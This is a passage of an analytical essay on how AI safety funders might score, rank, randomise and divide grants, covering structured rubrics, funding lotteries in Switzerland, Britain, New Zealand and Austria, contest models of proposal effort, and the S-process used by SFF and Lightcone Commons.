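Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony drew on this hiring research to design the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a method for large business decisions. They published it in 2019 in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review. A short guide, *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, gives the steps. The group first agrees on the factors that matter, and different analysts assess each one, comparing the option with similar cases where they can. The group discusses the factors one at a time and only then considers the decision as a whole. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said the purpose was "to delay intuition". The group may still use its intuition at the end, once it has the separate assessments.

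The delay should help against a good pitch because it leaves less room for a halo effect. But Kahneman and Sibony designed the protocol mainly to reduce noise, as they explain in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise*. The protocol can't correct for polish that impresses every analyst.

As an example, suppose an applicant wants £120,000 to find out whether AI models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. Three evaluators, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each read the proposal alone and score it from 1 to 5 on four questions:

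- **Importance:** if the project worked, would AI developers or other researchers do anything differently?
- **Method:** could the planned experiment give a clear answer?
- **Ability:** has the applicant done anything of comparable difficulty?
- **Need:** would the work go undone without this grant?

Each point on the scale has a description. For method, a 3 means that the experiment's result would have more than one plausible explanation, and a 5 means that the plan rules out the main alternatives. The evaluators submit their scores before anyone speaks to the applicant. They then hold a call with the applicant, discuss what they heard and may change their scores. The software keeps the original scores and prompts them for a reason for any change. The funder supports projects that average at least 3.8.

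| Factor | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4 → 5 | 5 | 3 → 4 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Method | 2 → 4 | 2 → 4 | 3 → 4 | 2.33 | 4.00 |
| Ability | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Need | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| All four | 3.25 → 4.00 | 3.50 → 4.00 | 3.25 → 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.92 |

The method scores rose for a good reason. The evaluators had worried that the test tasks might be easier than the real ones. The applicant explained, as the proposal had not, that the tasks in each pair would be identical except for the clues that one was a test.

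The importance scores rose too, but Ana's reason was that the applicant "really understands what's at stake", and Chloe's was similar. Neither had learned anything new about what the result would change. Without those two increases, the project would average 3.75 and miss the bar. The funder can ask Ana and Chloe for a better reason, or have someone who wasn't on the call score importance from the written proposal. If each evaluator had given only one overall score, the funder would have seen the average rise from 3.33 to 3.92 and probably attributed the whole rise to the better explanation of the method.

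Keeping the first scores also protects them from the influence of other evaluators, since discussion can make a panel agree without making it more accurate. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a public grant round in 2026, suggested the same precaution for that round. The commenter worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or a recognisable name.

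### What a rubric can't do

A rubric can bring persuasiveness back as a criterion if it scores qualities like "clarity" or "vision", because a gifted writer will legitimately earn those points. Reasonable criteria can have this effect too. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, for example, is most excited by applicants with a clear theory of change. Someone who has thought hard about the problem will have one, but so will a good storyteller. The funder could instead ask which result would make the applicant abandon the approach and whether the plan could produce that result, and require evaluators to quote the passage that answers the question.

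Fame and personal connections can also affect scores through the criteria themselves. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) lists questions for judging whether an applicant suits a project, including how strongly people who have worked with the applicant endorse them. Scoring endorsements will favour well-connected applicants.

Scoring each criterion separately doesn't guarantee that reviewers judge each one independently either. In the experiment with the Nobel laureate's paper, his name also raised reviewers' marks for specific qualities. To address this, the protocol assigns each factor to a different person, which could work for a large grant but would be expensive for hundreds of small ones.

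Averaging the scores can also hide a serious flaw. A project that scores 5 for importance, ability and need but 1 for method averages 4.0 and would pass the bar of 3.8, although its experiment can't answer its question. Setting a minimum for each factor prevents this, as the Alignment Project in effect did by requiring applicants to pass all five criteria. But strict minimums can also eliminate unusual projects. A criterion such as the Foresight Institute's preference for milestones within three years suits experiments better than theoretical work on systems that don't exist yet.

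Finally, totals look more exact than they are. In the example, if one evaluator changes one score by one point, the average moves by 0.08, which is more than the gap between 3.75 and the bar. The rubric gives the funder good reason to look again at the importance scores, but not to think that a project at 3.80 is better than one at 3.75.

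## When should a funder draw lots?

A funder that can't tell whether a project scoring 3.80 is better than one scoring 3.75 could draw lots between them. Charm, fame and fluent prose can't sway a draw, so it appeals to anyone worried about persuasive pitches. But a draw ignores what the reviewers learned about the research, and how much that matters depends on which proposals go into it.

### Where to put the draw

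In a *full lottery*, every eligible application has the same chance and nobody judges the research. In a lottery above a quality threshold, reviewers decide only which proposals are good enough, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants this way since 2022. In a middle-band lottery, which keeps more of the reviewers' judgment, the funder supports the best proposals outright, rejects the weakest and draws lots among the rest. Drawing lots among proposals that reviewers have already judged fundable is usually called *partial randomisation*.

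Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, describe a small lottery among mid-ranked applications at the University of Leeds. Reviewers checked 26 new applications for research culture grants against six yes-or-no criteria. They rejected 14 and funded the six that met every criterion. Six more met five criteria, and the remaining money covered one of them, which was chosen using a random list.

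CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, also mentions drawing lots for the right to apply. The losers never have to write a proposal, but the funder eliminates them before seeing any of their ideas.

### What a draw gives up

If scores carry any information about research merit, ranking proposals gives higher expected merit than drawing lots among them, because a draw will sometimes pick a lower-scoring proposal over a higher-scoring one. The expected loss is small if the scores predict merit only weakly.

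Ranking picks better projects than lots even when persuasion affects the scores, as long as the scores also rise with merit. Lots would do better only if scores tended to fall as merit rose, for example because reviewers consistently marked down the unusual projects that would have turned out best. That could happen in some panels, but the link between scores and later citations in the NIH data was weak but positive.

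To see the size of the loss, suppose the Alignment Project, which had money for 60 proposals, had ranked the 101 on its shortlist by score. It could have funded the top 40, drawn 20 by lot from the next 40 and rejected the last 21. The table compares the average merit of proposals chosen this way with that from other ways of choosing 60, in standard deviations above the shortlist average. It assumes bell-shaped scores and an invented correlation of 0.3 between score and merit.

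| How the funder chooses 60 of 101 | Average score | Average merit |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 60 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Fund 40, draw 20 from the next 40 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Draw 60 from the top 80 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Draw 60 from all 101 | 0 | 0 |

The middle-band draw loses about 13% of what ranking achieves, and the draw from the top 80 loses about 45%. These percentages would be the same for any positive correlation.

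A draw therefore has to make up for the loss in some other way. It could save effort or give applicants less reason to polish their proposals. It could be fairer, because applicants whom reviewers can't separate get equal chances, and nobody can decide a close call by the applicant's name. It could also add variety, because a panel that applies the same taste to every close call will keep turning down the same kind of project, while a draw will let some of them through. In a field as divided as alignment, that variety might well justify losing the 0.03 standard deviations of merit that the middle-band draw gives up in this example.

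### How the Swiss decide what is too close to call

Someone still has to decide how wide the middle band should be. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's main public research funder, uses statistics for this. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method. Their model treats each panel member's score as the sum of four parts: the average for all proposals, the quality of this proposal, the harshness or leniency of this panel member, and noise. The model doesn't produce a single figure for a proposal's quality, θ. It produces a range of plausible values, from which the SNSF can work out the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. The *expected rank* of proposal *i* is

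ERᵢ = 1 + Σ P(θₖ ≥ θᵢ)

where the sum runs over every other proposal *k*. If a proposal has two rivals, and the chances that they are at least as good are 30% and 60%, its expected rank is 1.9.

The SNSF then places a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal on the list that it can afford. It puts a 50% credible interval around each proposal's expected rank, which is a range with an even chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose intervals cross the line are candidates for the draw.

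Heyard and colleagues tried this on fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. Five were clearly above the funding line and five clearly below it, so the method would draw two from the remaining four. It would also draw two from four in the science and engineering panel. In the humanities, social sciences and biology, a clear gap at the funding line made a draw unnecessary.

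Statistics can measure how uncertain a ranking is, but the funder has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a lottery. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% interval a political choice, made to keep the lottery groups small because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would send many more proposals into the draw. The method corrects for a harsh reviewer, but neither it nor simple averaging corrects for a pitch that impressed the whole panel.

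After a pilot from 2018 to 2020, the SNSF allowed draws in all its funding schemes. The first draw in its main project scheme, in March 2021, affected only 9 of 278 proposals, according to the SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. The SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* also allows the committee to reject the whole tied group instead of drawing lots. An alignment funder with three or four reviewers per proposal would have much wider intervals than a Swiss panel, where a dozen or more people may vote, so it would probably find far more ties.

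### The effort that contests waste

The most ambitious argument for lots concerns the work that goes into losing and winning proposals alike. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a funding round as a contest in which researchers pay to compete. Each researcher has a project of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal, *x*, to write for it. Their payoff is

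(*v* + *v*₀)η(*x*) − (1 − *k*)*c*(*v*, *x*)

Here η(*x*) is the chance of winning with a proposal of strength *x*, and *v*₀ is any private reward, such as a promotion. *c*(*v*, *x*) is the research a researcher gives up to write the proposal, and *k* is the share of that loss they recover because writing sharpens their ideas. Stronger proposals take more work to write, but a good project is easier to write up than a poor one, which is why funders can learn anything about merit from proposals.

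If reviewers judge proposals perfectly, everyone whose project is above the cutoff writes an equally strong proposal, just strong enough that researchers below the cutoff don't compete. For a researcher exactly at the cutoff, the effort lost to writing equals the value of winning. When funding shrinks, the cutoff rises and every winner has to put more effort into writing.

The table shows this calculation with Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative values, where *v* ranges from 0.25 to 1, good projects are rare, *k* is one third and private rewards are zero.

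| Rule | Average value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per grant | Net gain per grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest that funds the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Contest that funds the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Best 45% qualify, and lots pick a third of them | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The contest for the top 15% funds better projects than the lottery but produces less net benefit for science, because the winners' effort on their proposals uses up most of the benefit. Applicants to the lottery compete for a one-in-three chance of a grant, so they put in a third of the effort. Gross and Bergstrom prove that the net gain per grant depends on the share of applicants who qualify for the draw, regardless of how few then win. Private rewards such as promotion make a contest worse, because applicants put more work into their proposals and the same projects win.

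The model's values are illustrative and not based on data, so the size of the saving is unknown. The paper does give two cases in which the stakes seemed to drive the effort. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application in 2014, but researchers then spent more time on applications. Two divisions of NSF switched to a two-stage process partly to reduce applicants' work, and it didn't fall meaningfully. Using AI to write proposals may not save time either. In the model, if polishing a proposal takes half as much time, everyone polishes more until they have lost as much research time as before.

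Funders can't get the full saving in applicants' effort while losing only a little merit. A draw that affects 9 proposals out of 278 gives applicants almost no reason to write less. Gross and Bergstrom also analyse lotteries that give better tiers better odds. Both the waste and the average merit in these lotteries are between those of a contest and a plain lottery. The Alignment Project example would be a lottery of this kind.

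For a lottery to save effort, applicants also have to know about the draw and believe that extra work is pointless, and so far few report doing less. In a survey of applicants to a New Zealand lottery, 75% said the draw had not changed how long they spent on the proposal. The model describes long-running schemes in which applicants have learned how much effort is worthwhile, so the saving it predicts might appear later.

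### Trials in New Zealand and Britain

New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots among shortlisted applicants in 2013, which allowed researchers to run a randomised trial of the effects of grants. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won the draw published at 0.95 times the rate of those who lost and collected citations at 1.06 times the rate. But the 95% intervals ran from 0.67 to 1.39 for publications and from 0.79 to 1.43 for citations, so the results are consistent with a grant cutting a winner's publications by a third or raising them by more than a third. In a note from Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre, Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, calls the results inconclusive and the trial an important proof of concept.

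The trial measured the effect of winning money, not whether lots choose better or worse than a panel. It improves on the Dutch study of narrow winners and losers because chance decided who won, so the two groups should differ only by luck.

The British Academy's scheme is larger and provides more evidence about who applies. Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial* reports that applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to more than 1,100 in the latest. About 60% of applicants have passed the threshold in each round since the draw began. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) used applications to two of the academy's fellowships as a comparison. They estimated that the draw brought in about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British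 Asian researchers.

The awards also changed, with Asian and Asian British researchers receiving 11% of grants before the switch and 17% after it. But their share of applications rose by the same 6 points, from 13% to 19%, so the awards seem to have changed mainly because different people applied. These researchers still received a slightly smaller share of grants than of applications. A fair draw could produce this gap only by luck, so it may have arisen when assessors decided who passed the threshold.

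The extra applications also take time to write. With 1,100 applicants instead of 600, the total effort falls only if each person spends less than 55% as long as before, so the academy may have increased the total work while widening its field.

### What did the lottery change in Austria?

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) runs 1000 Ideas, a programme for risky early-stage research that has made 107 grants of about €150,000 each from 1,135 applications. Two members of the FWF's board score each anonymous proposal. An international jury then recommends some for immediate funding and declares others worthy of funding. The board draws lots among this second group, using sealed letters, to pick about as many winners as the jury recommended.

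*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports that applicants' past citations mattered less under the lottery and that unconventional research profiles did better. Vingre's shorter article, *Funding high-risk research*, presents this as evidence that drawing lots changes what gets funded. The evaluation also found that citations were more widely spread than in the FWF's ordinary grants, and that many projects didn't go as planned. But the programme combines lots with anonymity, small grants and a call for daring ideas, so the draw probably explains little of this.

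Among proposals that reviewers decided, past citations had no link with winning, so a draw had no such link to weaken. Applicants with citations one standard deviation above average were 0.2 percentage points less likely to win, which is effectively zero, probably because the reviewers didn't know who they were. In the draw, such applicants were 16 points less likely to win, while those whose earlier work had combined unusual fields were about 10 points more likely. A fair draw gives every proposal the same chance, so these differences can only be luck, which can produce large differences when there are few proposals. Vingre and colleagues warn that the small pool makes these results only indicative.

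The spread of citations seems to come mostly from the kind of researcher who applies. After adjustments, the standard deviation was 3.01 for funded 1000 Ideas researchers and 2.45 for researchers with ordinary FWF grants. The gap between programmes was nearly as wide among unsuccessful applicants (2.97 and 2.52), although that gap could be due to chance.

The jury also seems to have been more willing to fund risky projects than critics of peer review who favour a draw would expect. Of the applicants it funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their project had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who went into the draw and 40% of those rejected earlier. The groups are small (30 and 39 people for the first two), but nothing in these figures suggests that the programme needed a draw to fund risky work.

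According to Vingre, around a quarter of awardees missed their original aims. In the evaluation's survey of 56 awardees, 21% reported that a major approach or hypothesis had failed, and 45% were still working. Excluding those still working, nearly 40% reported such a failure. The FWF had told applicants in its call that it wanted the "courage to fail", so a high failure rate would be likely with or without a draw.

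A fairer test would compare the projects that the jury picked outright with those that won the draw, since both groups applied anonymously to the same call. The FWF plans to continue the programme with anonymity and the option of lots if its budget allows, so there should be more projects to compare.

### Gaming, prestige and harm

Drawing lots can reward people for applying often. If 800 applications entered a full lottery for 60 grants, each would have a 7.5% chance, and someone who sent in ten would have a 54% chance of winning at least once. Writing extra applications takes little effort with AI. A limit of one application per person removes most of this advantage, and a threshold removes the careless entries. The FWF also bars rejected proposals from the next round unless they had reached the worthy pool.

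A good pitch can still help a proposal pass the threshold for entering the lottery. At Leeds, where the process was meant to reduce bias, one of the two compulsory criteria was whether the proposal could "persuasively articulate" the problem it addressed. A reviewer there also noticed that passing more applications lowered the chances of each. A reviewer who favoured one proposal could therefore help it by failing its rivals.

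How much a draw reduces the influence of persuasion depends on its design. If the Alignment Project funded its top 60 proposals, a pitch that moved a proposal above the cutoff would raise its chance of funding from zero to 100%. The middle-band draw has two cutoffs, at ranks 40 and 80, and crossing either one raises the chance by 50 percentage points. Each successful pitch gains half as much, but about twice as many applicants are close enough to a cutoff to benefit, so the total influence of persuasion hardly changes. Drawing 60 from the top 80 would leave one cutoff, and crossing it would raise the chance by 75 points. That would reduce the influence of persuasion by about a quarter but give up almost half the benefit of ranking. A funder mainly worried about persuasion would probably do better to hide names and collect independent scores before drawing any lots.

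Winners may also get less credit. In the Austrian survey, 22% of awardees and 30% of unfunded applicants associated lots with a smaller gain in reputation. The FWF deals with this by never telling winners whether they got in by lot. The SNSF tells everyone affected by a draw, so the losers learn that their proposals were very good, which may encourage them to apply again. Gross and Bergstrom would welcome some loss of prestige, because universities might then stop judging people by the grants they win. Some loss of prestige could be useful in alignment funding too, where evaluators sometimes treat an early grant as an endorsement. If later evaluators knew that a grant had come from a draw, they would have more reason to look at the work.

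Some applicants dislike funding lotteries. Three of the 12 Leeds applicants who answered a survey said the draw had made them more reluctant to apply, and the survey missed anyone the draw had stopped from applying. In Austria, 81% of awardees but only 57% of unfunded applicants found the lottery acceptable, while 97% and 85% found anonymity acceptable.

Small draws can also produce lopsided results. CoARA warns that all the money could go to one discipline. If 10 of the 40 proposals in the Alignment Project's middle band were theoretical, there would be about a 3% chance that two or fewer of them would win. Leeds planned to repeat its draw if the result favoured a privileged group, but people may then suspect that organisers will keep drawing until they like the result. It would be better to hold separate draws for theory and experiments, with the number of winners in each fixed beforehand.

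Alignment funders have a more serious problem than most science funders because some projects could do harm. A study of deception might involve training a deceptive model, a paper on breaking safeguards might help people break them, and a method for controlling AI might also make it more capable. If only one reviewer sees the danger, the project's average score could still be high enough to enter the draw, and it might win. The funder should therefore check for harm before the draw and remove any project that fails, whatever its score. It should also require reviewers to describe the specific danger in writing, or they could veto work they merely dislike.

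### What winners and losers could teach a funder

A draw lets a funder fairly compare applicants who got the money with those who didn't. In the Alignment Project example, 20 winners and 20 losers would all have passed the same review and come from the same part of the ranking. Two or three years later, independent researchers could grade each applicant's best work without knowing who had won.

Forty cases would reveal only large effects. If the grades have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

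√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.9 standard deviations. For example, if 30% of the losers produced something that other researchers used, about 73% of the winners would have to do so. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) recommends aiming for at least a 90% chance where feasible, which would require a difference of about 1.0 standard deviations. With five such rounds, totalling 200 people, a difference of 0.4 would be enough for an 80% chance of detection, or 49% of winners against 30% of losers. The Alignment Project may never run five rounds, so several funders would have to agree on the same grading and pool their results.

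One round could still settle the simpler question of whether the projects happened at all. In Austria, 56% of awardees said theirs would not have gone ahead without the grant. Awardees have reason to overstate the grant's importance, but if they are right, 44% of losing projects would go ahead anyway. If 95% of winning projects went ahead, forty cases would almost certainly reveal the difference. If most of the losing projects went ahead too, the funder would learn that it was paying for work that didn't need its money.

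A funder that uses a lottery to measure the effect of its grants would have to track what support the losers got elsewhere. If half of them found an equal grant, the measured effect of winning would shrink by about half, and the funder might wrongly conclude that money made little difference. So the application form should ask applicants for permission to contact them later, whether or not they win.

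The same round would also modestly test the reviewers. The 40 projects they chose outright and the 20 that won the draw would all be funded, so graders could compare their results. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the projects chosen outright should do better by about 0.37 standard deviations, but one round would have only about a one in four chance of detecting that difference. If the drawn projects did just as well over several rounds, the funder would have learned that its reviewers' finer distinctions were worth little, and it could widen the middle band.

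To learn whether lots work better than a panel, which none of these comparisons would show, a funder would have to assign calls, or halves of a call, to each method at random. Stafford and colleagues point out that with 100 applications, four reviews of each and a 10% success rate, a study of reviewers' behaviour has 400 reviews to work with, but a study of what the funded projects achieve has only 10 grants. A funder could therefore learn fairly soon whether a draw saves time or changes who applies, but would need many years, or many partners, to learn whether it leads to better research.

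## How should a funder divide money among evaluators, projects and stages?

A draw can settle which of several similar projects gets a grant, but the funder also has to decide how much to give each project, whose judgment to follow and whether to pay everything at the start. These decisions affect how much a persuasive pitch helps an applicant. Charming one evaluator does little for an applicant who needs the support of a whole panel. Letting a single evaluator approve a grant makes that charm sufficient, but it also means an unusual project can be funded when only one person understands it.

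### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method of dividing money the *S-process* (the S stands for simulation). Lightcone Commons began using a version of it in 2026.

At SFF, evaluators draw a curve for each project showing the value of each additional dollar, from the first dollar to the point where more money would do no good. The evaluators read each other's notes, argue about them and redraw their curves. The funder then draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much the funder would like to give through that evaluator before turning to another.

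The software allocates the money in small slices. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, the evaluators take turns giving a slice to the project they value most at that point. Each slice moves the project along every evaluator's curve, so nobody pays for what a colleague has already covered. The funder decides last, after seeing where the money would go. Habryka told Austin Chen that a funder who had planned to give $2 million might read the evaluators' reasoning and give only $200,000, or nothing.

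*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), the platform's launch post, explains how several funders split the cost of a project. Suppose a funder giving $1 million in the round wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and another giving $3 million wants it to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, so the smaller funder pays $25,000 and the larger pays $75,000. Only the larger funder wants the project to receive more, so it pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of $125,000.

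This rule gives funders a reason to hide their interest. If the larger funder pretended not to care about the project, the smaller one would pay $100,000 alone, and the larger one would save $125,000. Evaluators can do the same by giving a low rank to a project they expect others to support. Habryka relies on funders to catch this, since they move last and can read the evaluators' reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks anyone gaming the system would be obvious, and credits SFF with shutting out those who try. That will be harder on a platform that hopes to attract many new funders with their own evaluators.

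Both programmes grew quickly in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had estimated $14 million to $28 million for the three tracks of its main round, but Manifund's tally puts the fund's giving for the year at $64 million. Lightcone Commons expected $15 million to $25 million in its first round and later forecast $45 million. Its report *The commons without the tragedy* says that the grants have been decided. Donors evidently trust the method with more money than its organisers expected, but it will take years to learn whether the projects were good.

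### Why one convinced evaluator is enough

Suppose three evaluators each direct $100,000. Five projects could each use $100,000, and the table shows how much each evaluator thinks a dollar to each project is worth, out of 10. For simplicity, this value stays the same until the project has received $100,000.

| Project | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of deception | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
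| Monitoring tool | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Benchmark | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Training course | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Robustness test | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

A funder who averages the scores supports the benchmark, the course and the robustness test. In the S-process, A pays for the theory, B for the monitoring tool and C for the benchmark. Averaging rejects the theory and the monitoring tool, the only two projects that excited anyone, because it favours projects that nobody dislikes. Averaging scores tended to have the same effect at the Long-Term Future Fund.

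The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also runs an artificial evaluator whose curves are the average of all the other evaluators' curves, so the fund's results allow a rough comparison with real money. The table shows some of the larger amounts from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Organisation | From human evaluators | From the average evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 | $0 |
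| PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour | $1,014,000 | $0 |
| FAR AI, a safety research group | $243,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $325,000 | $431,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $381,000 | $402,000 |

The average evaluator contributed to 31 of the 88 recommendations. It had $3.58 million of the $34.33 million, so its zero for MIRI may mean that its money ran out first or that other evaluators had already given MIRI enough. Its largest contributions still clearly differed from theirs.

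Nearly all of MIRI's money, $1,561,000, came from the Freedom Track, a group of three evaluators. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was an evaluator that year in the Main Track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. In 2024, MIRI received $54,000, all from the Freedom Track, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). At least two of that track's three evaluators served in both years, but the track directed over four times as much money in 2025, and MIRI's plans or the third evaluator may have changed too.

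The S-process can fund a project that some evaluators oppose. In 2025, at least two evaluators publicly disowned the recommendation to fund the company Ovelle Bio, which still received $667,000.

### When a lone champion helps

Other schemes give one person the power to fund a project. In *regranting*, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget from which they make grants on their own judgment. Manifund runs a regranting programme and publishes the reasons for the grants. SFF's speculation grants work similarly but also admit the applicant to the main round. In the Villum Experiment, the Danish programme with anonymous applications, each juror can pick one proposal to fund even if the other jurors would reject it.

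Suppose ten evaluators review a strong but strange project, and each has a 20% chance of recognising its merit. At least one will recognise it 89% of the time, but a majority will do so only 0.6% of the time. Suppose also that a weak project with a brilliant pitch has a 10% chance of persuading each evaluator. It will persuade at least one 65% of the time, and almost never a majority. If the funder receives ten of these weak projects for every strong but strange one, and funds any project that at least one evaluator supports, it will fund about seven weak projects for each strong one. That is worthwhile if the strong project produces more than about eight times what a grant costs. Otherwise the funder would do better to require a second supporter.

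These invented numbers also depend on the evaluators judging independently, which is less likely if they come from one circle. Of the seven evaluators Lightcone Commons had confirmed for its first round, one co-founded MIRI and another is its president. Letting any one of the seven fund a project protects unusual ideas less than it would if they all came from different schools of thought.

A champion is most useful when they know something the other evaluators don't. For example, they may have tried the method and know why the usual objection fails, which is a reason their colleagues can check. An evaluator who backs a project after being the only one to have dinner with the applicant is more likely to have been swayed by charm. Villum's rule reduces this risk because jurors never learn who the applicants are. Each juror also has only one pick, so they have to prefer the project to everything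 else they read, though they can still choose the best-written proposal.

People who can overrule reviewers seem to use that freedom to fund disputed projects. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy technology and lets its programme directors overrule outside reviewers. The directors tended to choose proposals on which the reviewers disagreed. This finding does not show that disputed proposals produce better research.

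Letting a single evaluator fund a project is a serious problem when the project could do harm. If twelve evaluators each have an independent 5% chance of missing the danger and wanting to fund the project, there is a 46% chance that at least one will. Lightcone Commons deliberately gives evaluators and funders no veto over each other's grants, though Lightcone Commons itself can refuse to process a payment. A shared check for harm would still leave evaluators free to disagree about merit.

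### Testing the judgment of quick grantmakers

SFF can compare what its Speculators gave an organisation with what its evaluators later recommended. If the evaluators recommend less, the organisation keeps the difference. In 2025, these differences totalled $590,000, about 8% of the $7.7 million in speculation grants to organisations on the final list. In 2024, they totalled $850,000, or 18% of $4.8 million. More than half of the 2024 total came from one lab at the Australian National University. Speculators had granted it $480,000, but the evaluators recommended only $32,000.

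The figures leave out organisations that got a speculation grant and then no recommendation, so Speculators and evaluators disagreed more often than the figures suggest. The differences also don't show who was right. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received speculation grants of $260,000 and $235,000 in those two years, while the evaluators recommended $53,000 and $85,000. Some Speculators may see merit there that most people miss, or the institute may be unusually good at persuading them.

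Speculators' budgets change over time through what the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) calls "impact futures". Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme, in which invited grantors can pay a project immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round's evaluators also support it, the first $10,000 they allocate goes back into the grantor's budget. If a grantor makes ten such grants and the evaluators support seven of the projects, $70,000 goes back into the budget.

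The refund gives grantors a reason to be careful, but it rewards them for predicting what evaluators will like. Grantors who back odd projects will run out of money sooner, even if the projects are good, while backing polished applicants will work well if the evaluators like polish too. Lightcone also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose grants later turn out to have helped, which would be a better but much slower test.

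### What the S-process rewards in applicants

Mowshowitz first served as an SFF evaluator in 2021. He wrote that the process in that round rewarded applicants for, among other things, asking for a lot of money, doing work that outsiders could easily understand, and knowing insiders. He says the core process has stayed the same.

The shape of the curves explains why a large request can pay. Suppose the value of a dollar starts at *v* and falls in a straight line to zero at *A*, the most the project could use. The evaluator keeps giving until the value falls to *c*, the value of their next-best option. The project then receives

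*x* = *A*(1 − *c*/*v*)

With *v* = 10 and *c* = 6, the project gets 40% of *A*. If the evaluator sets *A* to the amount requested, an applicant who asks for $100,000 gets $40,000, and one who asks for $500,000 gets $200,000. An evaluator could avoid this by estimating how much the project needs before looking at the request, but that takes time.

An applicant needs an enthusiastic evaluator, so it helps to know insiders and have a project that is easy to understand. An evaluator who barely understands a project, or has never heard of the people behind it, can leave it near the bottom of the list without objecting to it. The S-process protects a strange project only if one evaluator takes the time to understand it.

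SFF's matching pledges also favored people who are good at raising money. In 2025, applicants could accept part of their grant as a promise to match outside donations, and the algorithm raised their evaluations if they did. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million, including $1,392,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000. An applicant with many donors could accept such terms much more safely than a researcher with none.

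An evaluator who publicly criticised SFF's 2026 round liked the basic idea of several people competing to direct the money, and thought the decisions were moderately good. They estimated that the grants produced more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. Besides the workload, they complained mostly about the long application, the faulty software and the five months from deadline to decision. SFF's staff corrected some details, said they were fixing the software, and promised to interview evaluators after the round. Mowshowitz agreed with the specific criticisms but remained positive about the process overall.

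Habryka also complained to Chen that SFF had stopped speculation grants to all advocacy organisations during the 2026 round, leaving about 25 of them without money they had expected. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million, and said it was what finally made him build an alternative. The people who run a funding process can shut out a whole category of applicants even when evaluators are free to disagree.

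Lightcone Commons dropped several of SFF's rules. Applicants don't need a speculation grant first, and matching pledges get no special treatment. Evaluators rank projects instead of scoring them all, can ignore applications outside their field, and don't have to attend meetings. The application has four required parts, which applicants can edit after submitting. Lightcone Commons also dropped SFF's requirement that individual researchers find a charity to receive the money for them. That answers a complaint in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, which praised the S-process but described it as better suited to organisations than individuals.

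Some of these changes could make persuasion more effective. Evaluators who are allowed to skip applications will probably skip unfamiliar ones first. Lightcone's staff give each application several one-to-five-star ratings before evaluators read it. A commenter on the launch post asked whether these ratings would influence where the money goes, and they easily could unless Lightcone hides them until an evaluator has ranked the project.

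### Does paying evaluators move the contest up a level?

Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct. If the first round had distributed $20 million equally through the seven confirmed evaluators, each would have earned about $57,000. Habryka estimates that a new evaluator needs at least 60 to 80 hours for their first round, so the pay would be roughly $700 to $950 an hour. Evaluators who work longer or attract less money will earn less per hour, but the fee still gives them a reason to seek funders' trust.

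Funders choose evaluators partly by reading their notes and watching recordings of their debates. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust anyone spend about ten hours on this, and he expects evaluators who avoid discussion to attract less money. A fluent, confident evaluator will therefore have an advantage over a hesitant one with better judgment, as a fluent applicant does over a hesitant one. Evaluators also earn more if funders give more, so an evaluator who concludes that most applications are poor has a financial reason not to say so.

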